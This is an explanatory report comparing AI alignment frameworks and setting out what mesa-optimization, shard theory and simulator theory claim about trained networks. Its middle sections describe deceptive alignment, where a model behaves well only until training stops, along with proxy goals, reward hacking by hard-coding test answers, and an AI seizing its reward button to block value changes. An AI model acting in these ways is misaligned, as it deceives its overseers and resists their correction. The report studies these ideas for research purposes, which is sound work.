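# Rival frameworks in AI alignment and why they rarely engage with one another

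## What is an alignment framework, and who made these five?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend. Some of the work is practical and concerns models that companies already sell, while some is theoretical and concerns more capable future systems. In the theoretical work, researchers have to decide what kind of thing such a system would be before they can say how it might go wrong. An alignment framework is a set of concepts and claims for doing this, usually developed by one person or a small group, about what AI systems are and how to align them. Five of these frameworks appeared between 2019 and 2022: mesa-optimization, natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism, simulator theory and shard theory. The people who developed them published on the same websites and in several cases knew one another, which raises the question of how far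 they tested their theories against each other.

### Terms from machine learning and decision theory

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour by hand. They set up a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and choose an objective function (or loss) that scores how well the network does on each example. An algorithm called gradient descent then computes which small change to each parameter would improve the score on the current batch of examples, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the cycle many times. The engineers know the data, the loss and the layout of the network, but they have to find out afterwards what procedure inside the network produces the good scores, and they may not be able to.

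In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment. It receives an observation, outputs an action, and sometimes gets a number called the reward, which the designers have attached to outcomes they like. The policy is the network's rule for choosing actions based on observations, and training shifts it toward actions that came before high reward. A program that earns one point at the exit of a maze and nothing elsewhere should end up with a policy that heads for exits. But reward affects the network by changing its parameters during training, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the finished network aims at reward or at exits.

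Language models start with pretraining. Engineers feed a network an enormous body of text, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to whatever word, or piece of a word, comes next. This is called self-supervised learning because the right answers come from the text itself, without human labels or rewards. To generate text, a program samples one word from the network's predictions, appends it to the passage, and runs the network again on the longer passage. Companies usually train the pretrained model further, partly by reinforcement learning, so that it behaves as an assistant.

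Expected utility comes from decision theory. A utility function U gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Offered a choice between a certain utility of 4 and a coin flip between 10 and 0, it takes the coin flip, which averages 5. Calculating this average requires a definite probability for every outcome, and an agent in a world it barely understands may have no good grounds for assigning these probabilities.

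### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Four of the five frameworks began as forum posts, and the fifth appeared on the forums in the same week as the paper that introduced it. LessWrong is an online forum and community for people who want to improve their reasoning and decisions. By 2015 its activity had fallen to a fraction of its earlier level, and a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017, according to the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement. That team also built the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on alignment. It opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described its purpose as making it easier for newcomers to start technical research.

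The two sites share a database. Every post on the Alignment Forum appears on LessWrong automatically, while only a vetted group can post to the Alignment Forum without review. In its first three years several hundred researchers contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, by the count in the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*

### The five founding texts

Mesa-optimization came first. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that searches over options to achieve some objective, and what that objective would be. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the training process that produced it. They also distinguished outer alignment, which means getting the training objective to match what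 the programmers want, from inner alignment, which means getting the trained model's own objective to match the training objective.

Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant wrote the paper and submitted it on 5 June 2019. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, announced it two days later. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano with raising similar concerns earlier, Yudkowsky under the name "optimization daemons". Hubinger had been an intern at OpenAI, where he worked with Christiano, and was a research fellow at MIRI by the time of his interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2021).

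John Wentworth developed his work on natural abstractions in a series of forum posts that began in December 2019. In June 2020 he wrote up the more settled parts in *Public Static*, which lists no institution for him. He wanted to know which information about a system one can discard and still predict what happens far from it. A street map, for example, leaves out potholes and building facades but still shows the shortest route across town. He later conjectured that many different learning systems would arrive at much the same summaries. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) describes his larger aim as understanding agency, in bacteria and financial markets as well as in machines.

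Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, introduced infra-Bayesianism in August 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from a gap in learning theory, whose usual guarantees assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner can consider. An advanced AI could not satisfy that assumption, because its environment is the whole world, including the AI itself and possibly other, more complex agents. In infra-Bayesianism, a belief can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each choice by the worst case in the set. They put the first version together in five months. Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote everything up and filled out the proofs. Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI when she appeared on AXRP in March 2021. Even sympathetic readers struggled with the sequence; adamShimi, who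 wrote an introduction to it, called it "really dense".

Simulator theory was a response to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Earlier writers had sorted possible AIs into agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains in *Janus' Simulators*. A pseudonymous researcher called janus, then at the alignment company Conjecture, thought that GPT-3 was none of these. Conjecture's *Simulators*, dated 2 September 2022, less than three months before ChatGPT came out, opens by asking what AI would look like if self-supervised learning were the way to reach general intelligence. janus answers that the model is a simulator, comparable to a law of physics, and that the characters in its text, called simulacra, are things the law sets in motion.

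Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, were the main developers of shard theory. With Charles Foster and Logan Smith as co-authors, they began the *Shard Theory* sequence of posts on 14 July 2022 (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022). The central essay came out later, in the same week as janus's. Pope and Turner asked how human values form in the brain. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes their answer, which is that values are influences on decisions that past reward has strengthened and particular contexts activate. Others on the project extended the account to artificial networks. *Shard Theory: An Overview* covers both trained models and people, and gives the aim as explaining how a learner's reward schedule relates to the values it ends up with.

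### Frameworks, agendas, hypotheses and methods

Researchers use these words loosely. *Shard Theory: An Overview* calls shard theory a "research program", and *Disagreements about Alignment*, a LessWrong essay on how the field might settle its disputes, uses "framework" to cover theories, research agendas and paradigms. The distinctions are still worth keeping, because different things can go wrong with each kind.

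A research agenda is a plan of work. In *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction to the framework, Brittany Gelb explains that infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda. The agenda could stall even if the mathematics remained sound. A hypothesis is a single claim that could be false. The natural abstraction hypothesis, in the wording that LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* takes from Wentworth, is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If experiments showed two good networks dividing the same data in unrelated ways, that would count heavily against the hypothesis but leave Wentworth's definition of abstraction intact. A method is a way of finding things out and isn't tied to any one framework. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, can be used to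 look for either a mesa-optimizer or shards.

### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The word comes from Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which a mature field has a paradigm, meaning a shared set of theories, problems and standards for judging solutions. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from the research group Dovetail, says that alignment has no such agreed set of concepts and methods, though researchers broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need one. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* quotes a harsher dictionary definition, "a science at a primitive stage of development". Most people who use the word mean only that two competent researchers can disagree about what would count as progress.

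### The claim and what would test it

This report examines the claim that these five frameworks grew up side by side, with few direct comparisons between them and few shared predictions. Their authors did have some contact with one another. Turner helped to edit Kosoy and Appel's introduction, and Hubinger commented on drafts of janus's essay. *Shard Theory: An Overview* came out of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, where its author worked under Wentworth. Readers also seem to have been interested in comparisons. When the Alignment Forum polled 34 of its first users on what they wanted to read, informal discussion of methods, background assumptions and reasons for choosing one agenda over another scored 4.1 out of 5, close behind new theoretical research at 4.4. The sample was tiny and made up of enthusiasts, but they were the people who would have read the comparisons.

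In most sciences, rival theories have to engage with each other because they predict different results, and experiments build up evidence against one of them. *Disagreements about Alignment* argues that alignment may be an exception. The frameworks differ partly over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans across a range of domains, and nobody had such a system to experiment on when the essay appeared. Researchers also disagree about how much a result on a weaker system reveals about a stronger one. Optimists would apply the result to the stronger system unchanged, while the most pessimistic researchers would learn nothing from it.

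This is a fair point about the far future, but it is less persuasive about existing networks, which several of the frameworks address. Shard theory includes predictions about reinforcement learners. Mesa-optimization is harder to check because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so researchers have to examine a network's internals, not just its behavior, to establish that it is one. Infra-Bayesianism consists largely of theorems, and an experiment can show at most that a theorem's assumptions fit the world badly.

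Turning a disagreement into a prediction is difficult, even for people who are trying. In the comments under a summary of shard theory by the forum author LawrenceC, a critic argued that reinforcement learning selects for agents that maximize reward, or something very like it, and that such agents would keep doing so after training. A defender replied that trained agents routinely fail to get the maximum reward. For example, a StarCraft-playing program that could collect a million points from a glitch requiring 300 precise actions would never stumble on the glitch, so training would never reinforce it. The defender gave a 2–5% probability to agents that decide mainly by a close stand-in for reward, and about 60% to agents that care about reward at least somewhat. The critic wrote, "I'm not sure I understand what we disagree on at the moment." A discriminating prediction, one that a framework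 makes and a rival denies, would have given them an experiment for which they expected different results.

The claim is stronger if the founding authors seldom cite or answer one another, if outsiders write most of the comparisons, and if nobody can point to a discriminating prediction that was recorded before the experiment. It is weakened by every author who changed a claim after a rival's objection, and by every shared testbed, a model or environment on which supporters of two frameworks agreed in advance to try their ideas. Counting forum replies will not be enough, since a long thread can end with neither side having changed its view. The claim could also be true without being much of a criticism. A theory of how reward shapes a network and a theory of how to choose under deep uncertainty may have no result to disagree about, in which case their separation needs no more explanation than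 that of any two specialties.

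## What do mesa-optimization, shard theory and simulator theory say about trained models?

Mesa-optimization, shard theory and simulator theory all describe trained neural networks, so if any of the five frameworks can contradict one another about an experimental result, these three should. Hubinger and his co-authors worry that the network may search for the best option, while Pope and Turner expect a loose collection of drives built up by reward, and janus expects a predictor that can play any part. Each account also has weaknesses that are apparent without comparing it to a rival.

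### Mesa-optimization and its two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. A bottle cap reliably holds water in the bottle, but it runs no search, so the only optimizer involved is the person who designed it. Training has tuned an ordinary image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier, like the bottle cap, runs no search.

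Suppose, however, that the network gradient descent finds is one that does its own searching. There are now two optimizers, one inside the other. The training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose between networks is the base objective, O_base. The trained network is the mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose between actions is the mesa-objective, O_mesa. Write θ for the network's parameters and π for a policy, and assume that the network is perfect at its own search. Then

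θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here argmax means "whichever choice gives the highest value", and E is the average over situations. The right-hand equation describes the network, which follows the policy that does best by O_mesa, given its parameters. The left-hand equation describes training, which compares the policies that different parameters produce and keeps the parameters whose policy does best by O_base. O_mesa doesn't appear in the left-hand equation. Training scores what the network does, so two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score whenever they act alike on the training data.

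The programmers write O_base, but O_mesa is whatever objective happened to produce good scores. Once training ends, the network's actions depend only on O_mesa. The mesa-optimizer is the whole network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against imagining it as a small agent inside the network.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the base objective and the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from watching the system. More formally, the behavioral objective is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working back from behavior to goals, would recover. Everything has a behavioral objective in this sense, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap, so an engineer learns nothing from knowing that a system has one.

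### Why training might produce a searcher

The 2019 argument on this point is theoretical by choice. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and they offered a toy model in place of examples. Imagine an environment made up of N situations, each of which requires its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself, every time it runs, costs training f(x) bits. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning fixed habits, and training has to spread them over all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

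(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and training settles on the x that makes this largest. For a smoothly rising cost, that happens where f′(x) = N: more internal search is worth having until one extra bit of it costs N bits of training.

As an invented example, suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With 2 situations, the best x is 1, and tuned habits supply 49.5 of the 50.5 bits. With 10 situations, the best x is 5, out of a total of 12.5 bits. With 20 situations, the best x is 10, which uses up the whole budget, and the network relies on search alone. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, such as that building a searcher takes the same amount of optimization however varied the environment is. Still, it explains why search might be useful to a network that acts in the open world but not to one that plays tic-tac-toe.

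Pressure toward short programs also favors mesa-optimizers. A general procedure for solving mazes takes up less space than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training that favors compact solutions could produce the general solver even from a single maze. A penalty on running time would instead favor memorized behavior, which is faster. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that any mesa-optimizer that still arose under that penalty would save time by pursuing a simple stand-in for the base objective. Gradient descent may also have trouble reaching a search algorithm, because it moves in small steps, nearly all of which must improve the score, and a partial search algorithm may score no better than none.

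### Pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a maze in which every door happens to be red and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, so training doesn't distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent competently makes its way to a red object instead of a door. Its mesa-objective agreed with the base objective on past data but not on new data, which they call pseudo-alignment. A robustly aligned mesa-optimizer has an objective that still agrees with the base objective as conditions change.

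"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes several ways a trained network can perform well in training while pursuing a different objective from the one it was trained on, mostly using cleaning robots as examples. In proxy alignment, the robot pursues something that was correlated with a clean floor during training. If it values sweeping dusty floors, it may scatter the dust again to keep sweeping. If it values dust in its vacuum cleaner, it may vacuum the soil from a potted plant. Approximate alignment is a milder problem, in which the network's objective is close to the training objective but differs slightly because the network can't represent it exactly. In suboptimality alignment, the robot behaves well because it is mistaken. For example, it wants as little matter as possible to exist and believes that vacuuming destroys dirt, so it cleans well until it learns otherwise.

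One reason to expect a trained model to pursue a proxy is that many objectives fit any finite set of training data, and few of them match the intended one. Another is that a proxy can take less computation to pursue. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes far more computation than disliking pain.

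### Deceptive alignment

In the most worrying kind of pseudo-alignment, the network knows what the base objective is and pursues it only as a means to something else. Hubinger and colleagues list the conditions they think this requires:

- The mesa-objective extends across parameter updates, so that what happens in later episodes counts. Otherwise the network has no reason to protect its objective from change, and it pursues that objective at once.
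- The network can model the fact that training selects it for some base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is. Otherwise it sees no connection between its present behavior and its future.
- The network expects the threat of modification to end, because training stops or because of something it does itself. Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that moves on a three-by-three grid for five episodes. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The training algorithm modifies the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If the agent heads for B in the first episode, the update replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can go to B in the other three. An agent that knows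 all this will therefore look perfectly aligned until training is over.

The example assumes that the agent knows the facts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a real network, if capable enough, could learn about its own training from its inputs, as people learned about evolution. But they say it is unclear when training would encourage a long-lasting objective. The most likely case they offer is a task that requires planning across episodes.

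"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that deception is the more probable outcome of long training on varied tasks, provided the conditions for deception hold. The base objective could enter the network as the network's own objective, or as part of its model of the world, as a fact about what training rewards. Once a deceptive network models the base objective well, it scores well, and training does little to change its mesa-objective. Since most objectives that fit the training data are pseudo-aligned, the one that gets locked in probably is too. The network's objective could instead come to "point to" its model of the base objective, which would be benign. But a network with such a model may already be behaving deceptively, and its good behavior would then remove the pressure to change.

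### Two definitions of inner alignment

The mesa-optimization account depends on the network containing a search and an explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that nobody had a general, precise definition of an optimizer. They added in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Researchers who later took up the idea disagreed about how much of its description of the network's internals to keep.

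Some researchers kept the whole search-based definition, under which inner misalignment means that the network runs an optimization algorithm whose explicit objective differs from the base objective. Solving alignment then means finding a base objective that rewards good behavior in every situation the model will meet, and making the mesa-objective match it. Others prefer a definition based on generalization, which doesn't mention the network's internals. Under this definition, a model is inner misaligned if it remains competent in unfamiliar situations but uses that competence to pursue something nobody wanted. Solving alignment then means getting the right behavior on the training data and making sure that no input leads to catastrophic behavior.

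The two definitions classify some agents differently. An agent that has only a bundle of reflexes for approaching red things fails in the maze with blue doors, so it is misaligned by the generalization test, although it has no mesa-objective that could be wrong. The generalization test is much easier to use because experimenters can apply it without examining the network's internals. But the test alone gives no reason to expect deception, because the argument for expecting it requires a model that reasons about training in order to pursue an objective.

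A forum user raised a more fundamental objection, questioning whether the base objective and the mesa-objective could ever be equal. In chess they could, because both can score a whole game. For an AI acting in the world, the reward is a function of a few measurements, such as camera images or a rater's verdict, while an objective about the future is a function of everything that happens. Functions with different inputs can't match until someone supplies a model that connects the measurements to the world. The same user also doubted that networks store an explicit objective at all and thought "behavioral patterns" a better description, which is close to shard theory's starting point.

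### How shard theory gets from reward to values

Hubinger and colleagues compared training to evolution, while Pope and Turner compare it to learning within a human lifetime. Introducing Pope on AXRP in 2023, Filan described shard theory as focusing on what AI training and this kind of learning have in common. Evolution selects among whole organisms, whereas learning makes many small changes to one brain, so Pope and Turner ask what each small change does.

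In the simplest policy-gradient method, a network in situation s takes action a and receives reward R. The training algorithm then changes the parameters according to

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s).

Moving the parameters along the gradient, ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s), makes the network more likely to take action a in situation s, and α sets the size of the step. The reward R enters only as a multiplier, so a large positive R produces a large step toward repeating the action, and a negative R produces a step away from it. The formula does not give the network R as an input or install R as its goal.

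Suppose a network can go left or right. One internal computation pushes it left and another pushes it right, each with a weight of 1, so it goes each way half the time. It goes left and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is +0.5 for the weight on the left-pushing computation and −0.5 for the other. With a learning rate α of 0.2, the weights become 1.1 and 0.9, and the network now goes left about 55% of the time in that situation. If the reward had been 0, the weights would not have changed.

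Turner drew the lesson in July 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and most readers remember shard theory in this form. That November he withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients, and the essay now claims only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The example shows why the general claim fails, since the update weakened the right-pushing computation even though it was as active as the left-pushing one. A note from September 2023 narrows the essay further, to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn a policy directly without a separate model of the environment. These methods include PPO, a standard algorithm for training language models.

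### The juice example

Pope and Turner use the example of a baby and a pouch of juice to show how a value forms. When the baby gets some juice into its mouth, the taste of sugar activates its reward circuitry, and learning strengthens whatever led to this, such as grabbing at a pouch within reach. At this stage the juice shard is little more than a reflex triggered by seeing a pouch.

Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and feel, and it forms a world model in which a pouch still exists when out of sight. Other computations can now lead to juice and be strengthened too. *shard theory is it true for humans*, a forum essay that checks the theory against psychology, gives as examples moving around to find the pouch and modeling where it might be. The shard now depends on the idea of juice in the baby's world model, so it can activate when no pouch is in sight. The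 shard is a desire for juice rather than for reward or even sweetness.

The baby also has shards for toys and for adults, and they may favor different plans. Pope and Turner describe the outcome as bidding, in which an active juice shard influences planning in whatever ways have led to juice in the past. In CHAI's example of an adult, a friendship shard forms when a friend smiles, the reward center activates, and learning strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke.

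As a theory of people, shard theory rests on strong assumptions, including that the cortex starts out close to blank and that reinforcement learning shapes most of what follows. Many human values are substantially heritable, which is a problem for a theory that derives them from experience. *shard theory is it true for humans* finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local. For example, someone who comes to believe that juice is bad for teeth can change their mind about it in every context at once, including contexts where they never received a reward.

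Shard theory also lacks the precision an engineer would need. At the end of 2022, it had no precise definition of a shard, no procedure for finding one in a network, and no account of how the planner weighs competing bids.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Turner disputes the assumption that a sufficiently capable agent trained on reward will try to get reward. He found this assumption throughout the field, including in textbooks and his own doctoral work. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Offered a choice between pizza with no reward signal and the signal with no pizza, it takes the signal. An agent can meet this definition without containing any explicit representation of reward.

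Turner then gives the example of eating pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see people. Few of those thoughts are about reward, so learning rarely strengthens thoughts about reward. A person who went in thinking "this will really activate my reward circuitry" would come to act for the sake of reward more often, and he accepts that this is one way to become a reward optimizer.

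Turner's example with a machine is an AI that puts away trash while a human presses a button to reward it. He calls the signal a "cognition-updater" to strip the word "reward" of its pleasant associations. Training has built up the AI's habits of noticing trash and picking it up. Later the AI understands that the button changes its own mind. Turner argues that it would then have no reason to press the button, because doing so would turn it into something that presses buttons, and less trash would get put away. He thinks this is also why most people who know about addictive drugs don't set out to become addicts. Pope, quoted in a footnote, adds that an AI that doesn't care about reward might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values, so the argument is less reassuring than it seems.

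The most common reply to Turner is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that it selects equally hard for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward when and only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red thing in its environment. Training that favors high reward then favors agents that seek the goal or seek red things just as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced creatures that mostly don't care about it. Turner and Hubinger both rely here on the fact that the training signal underdetermines the goal an agent learns.

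Convergence theorems prove that certain reinforcement learning algorithms reach the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that those guarantees depend on exploring everything. An algorithm that met the conditions would make its agent travel across the world and take cocaine if the reward were high enough, but a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon die.

How far the argument applies depends on the breadth of training. An agent trained on one task can learn to pursue any of many things that correlate with reward. Critics reply that when an agent is trained on thousands of unrelated tasks, very little correlates with reward in all of them except reward itself. Turner partly anticipated this in 2022, when he wrote that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, though he expected it to reinforce doing the tasks just as strongly.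 He also said that he had not analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. He later gave up an argument based on the fact that people acquire values long before they hear of the brain's reward system. The comparison fails for a language model, which has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them spontaneously.

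Reward hacking has made the dispute harder to follow. When a coding model writes the expected test answers directly into a program, critics take this as proof that it optimizes reward. Turner counts it as an unintended solution to the task, and he never said such solutions would be rare. A model whose goal is to pass the tests can write the same bad code as one whose goal is to get the reward signal.

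Turner concludes that engineers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximize and instead ask which training experiences build good values. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarizes his case against the usual strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function, training on it, and getting the AI to care only about that function. He argues that each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

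### Whether reflection would dissolve the shards

Even if shard theory is right about how values form, critics argue, a capable agent would eventually examine its values, notice that its shards conflict, and resolve the conflict by becoming the single-minded optimizer that proponents of older theories feared. The shards might compromise on one utility function, or one coalition might take over. Shard theory already describes some ways a takeover could happen. For example, a health shard that can plan will steer a person away from the candy store, so the candy shard never activates, is never strengthened again, and fades. People also disown some of their habits on reflection, and an AI that could rewrite itself could delete the habits it disowned. If its good behavior in training came from a balance among many shards, deleting a few could upset that balance.

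Turner replies that agents protect their values. An agent that values diamonds can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it lost that value, so it avoids losing it. The habits people want to lose are mostly weak and narrow, like a taste for sugar, and few people stop caring about others because they reflected on it. He applies the argument to AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about training an AI that makes large numbers of diamonds. The trainers get it to value diamonds early and preserve that value until the AI is reflective enough to manage changes in its own values. In December 2022 Turner added that he was not trying to produce a diamond maximizer. An agent that settles on optimizing one such quantity seemed to him "extremely hard and anti-natural".

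This answers only part of the objection. Even if no agent ends up caring about diamonds alone, one that cares about diamonds, art and its friends at fixed rates of exchange also has a utility function, and it can pursue that function just as relentlessly. The important question is whether concern for people survives the negotiation among shards, and with how much weight. Shard theory describes simple shards at the beginning ("if a diamond is near, go to it") and something like a parliament of planners at the end, but it explains very little about how one becomes the other. Turner has agreed that this step needs more serious work and suggested a mathematical theory of coalitions among values. Without such a theory, both sides base their arguments on what people are like.

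### How predicting text yields a simulator

Simulator theory begins with a different training signal, the next-word prediction of pretraining. The loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Let p(x | c) be the true frequency with which word x follows context c in the kind of text the model is learning from. The model's average loss in that context is

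−Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss when its output is the true conditional distribution, the probability of each next word given everything before it.

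If "rain" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "snow" 30%, a model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "rain" a 90% probability has a higher loss, 0.76, although it also ranks "rain" first. A model that gives "rain" a 100% probability has an infinite loss the first time "snow" follows instead. In Conjecture's post, janus contrasts a model that matches the probabilities with a utility maximizer, which is not supposed to become more random when it is uncertain.

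A model trained to predict text can also simulate it. The sentence "The answer is a question" gives the model several training examples, such as predicting "answer" from "The" and "is" from "The answer". A program can then generate text indefinitely by sampling a word from the model, adding it to the text and sampling again. If the conditional probabilities are right at every step, the generated text has the same statistics as the training text. janus calls this the simulation objective, and likens meeting it to inferring the laws of physics from observations.

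The mathematics describes a model with the minimum possible loss, which no actual network reaches. It also covers only the text the model trained on. janus acknowledges that many different "laws" could fit that text but make different predictions for prompts unlike any in it.

### Simulator and simulacrum

A prompt usually leaves open who is speaking. Suppose a story begins in the first person, and in text of this kind the narrator is the detective with probability 0.7 and the murderer with probability 0.3. The next sentence is "I had washed my hands twice before the police arrived." A detective would say this with probability 0.2 and a murderer with probability 0.6 (unrealistically high figures, but only their ratio matters). Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the detective and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the murderer. Dividing each by their sum, 0.32, gives new probabilities of about 0.44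 for the detective and 0.56 for the murderer.

An ideal predictor now continues the story with a mixture, weighted 44% to what a detective would say next and 56% to what a murderer would. The words the program draws from this mixture become new evidence about who is narrating. After one more sentence with the same likelihoods, the probability that the narrator is the murderer rises to about 79%. The narrator's identity becomes more definite as the text goes on, even though the model's parameters never change and never fixed which character was narrating.

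In janus's terms, the model is the simulator, and the detective and the murderer are simulacra. Beliefs and goals belong to the simulacra. Janus argues that one bad answer doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, since another prompt might produce a character who has it. Similarly, when a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the material, although those laws moved the student's pen. Training pushes the model toward realism rather than truth, and realistic text contains plenty of errors.

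janus draws a safety claim from this, the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals at all, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The model itself doesn't acquire those goals. One might still suspect it of having a goal of its own, such as making text easier to predict. janus thinks pretraining gives it no reason to, because the model never generates text during pretraining, and nothing scores it on the consequences of what it writes.

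janus calls GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", and leaves open whether a predictor might pick up some other mesa-objective. Turner commented that pretraining is less short-sighted than it looks. A model reuses its processing of each word when it predicts later words, so training shapes that processing partly to improve the later predictions. janus makes the same point in a footnote.

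### Objections to simulator theory

Oliver Habryka, who announced the Alignment Forum in 2018, wrote the sharpest criticism in the comments under Conjecture's post. He thinks its core thesis is wrong, and relies on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives a large number followed by its two prime factors. Whoever compiled the list multiplied the primes, which is easy, but a model predicting a line from left to right would have to factor the number, which can be enormously hard. Predicting text can therefore require more ability than its writer had, and a model that got very good at it might work in ways that look nothing like a simulation of people. Habryka had seen readers conclude from the post that language models could never become superhuman at various tasks.

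Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended a more modest reading: one can guess what a pretrained model will write by working out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far, and what that process would produce next. He grants that this is literally false, since no model will factor a large enough number, and he makes no claim about what happens inside the network. Habryka replied that this only restates the training task. He argued that one could also "predict" AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, by working out which moves are likely to win, without learning how it chooses its moves.

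Habryka is right about the mechanism, because the derivation from log loss doesn't show that a network runs anything like a step-by-step simulation inside. The distinction between simulator and simulacrum still holds however the network makes its predictions, because it concerns the relation between the model and the text.

The most important objection in practice is that hardly anyone uses a purely pretrained model. Pretraining is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and people or other programs score it. This removes janus's reason for expecting no goals, which was that training doesn't judge the model on what it writes. Shah accepted this limit, saying that his claims hold for base models (those that have only been pretrained) but fail for models trained on human feedback.

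The effect on the probabilities is easy to see in a common version of this training, which maximizes reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, for drifting away from the base model. If p₀ is the base model's distribution over texts and r(x) is the reward for text x, the best policy gives x a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β).

In the story about the murder, suppose that raters give a reward of 1 to any continuation in the detective's voice and 0 to any in the murderer's, and that β is 0.5. The detective's share rises from 0.44 to about 0.85. With β at 0.1, the murderer's share falls almost to zero. The model's probabilities now favor the speaker that the raters like and are no longer estimates of who would be speaking in human text.

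A defender of janus can point out that p₀ is still in the formula, so reinforcement learning has reweighted the old characters rather than created a new kind of thing. Zack Davis argued roughly this in the comments. He called the assistant that users talk to a simulacrum, distinct from "the AI itself", and thought this distinction alone justified the word. The defense is strongest when the penalty is large and the training short. When the penalty is small and the training long, the reward term can outweigh p₀, and experiments, including those on personas in 2025 and 2026, are needed to find out how much of the simulator is left.

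## What do natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism set out to prove?

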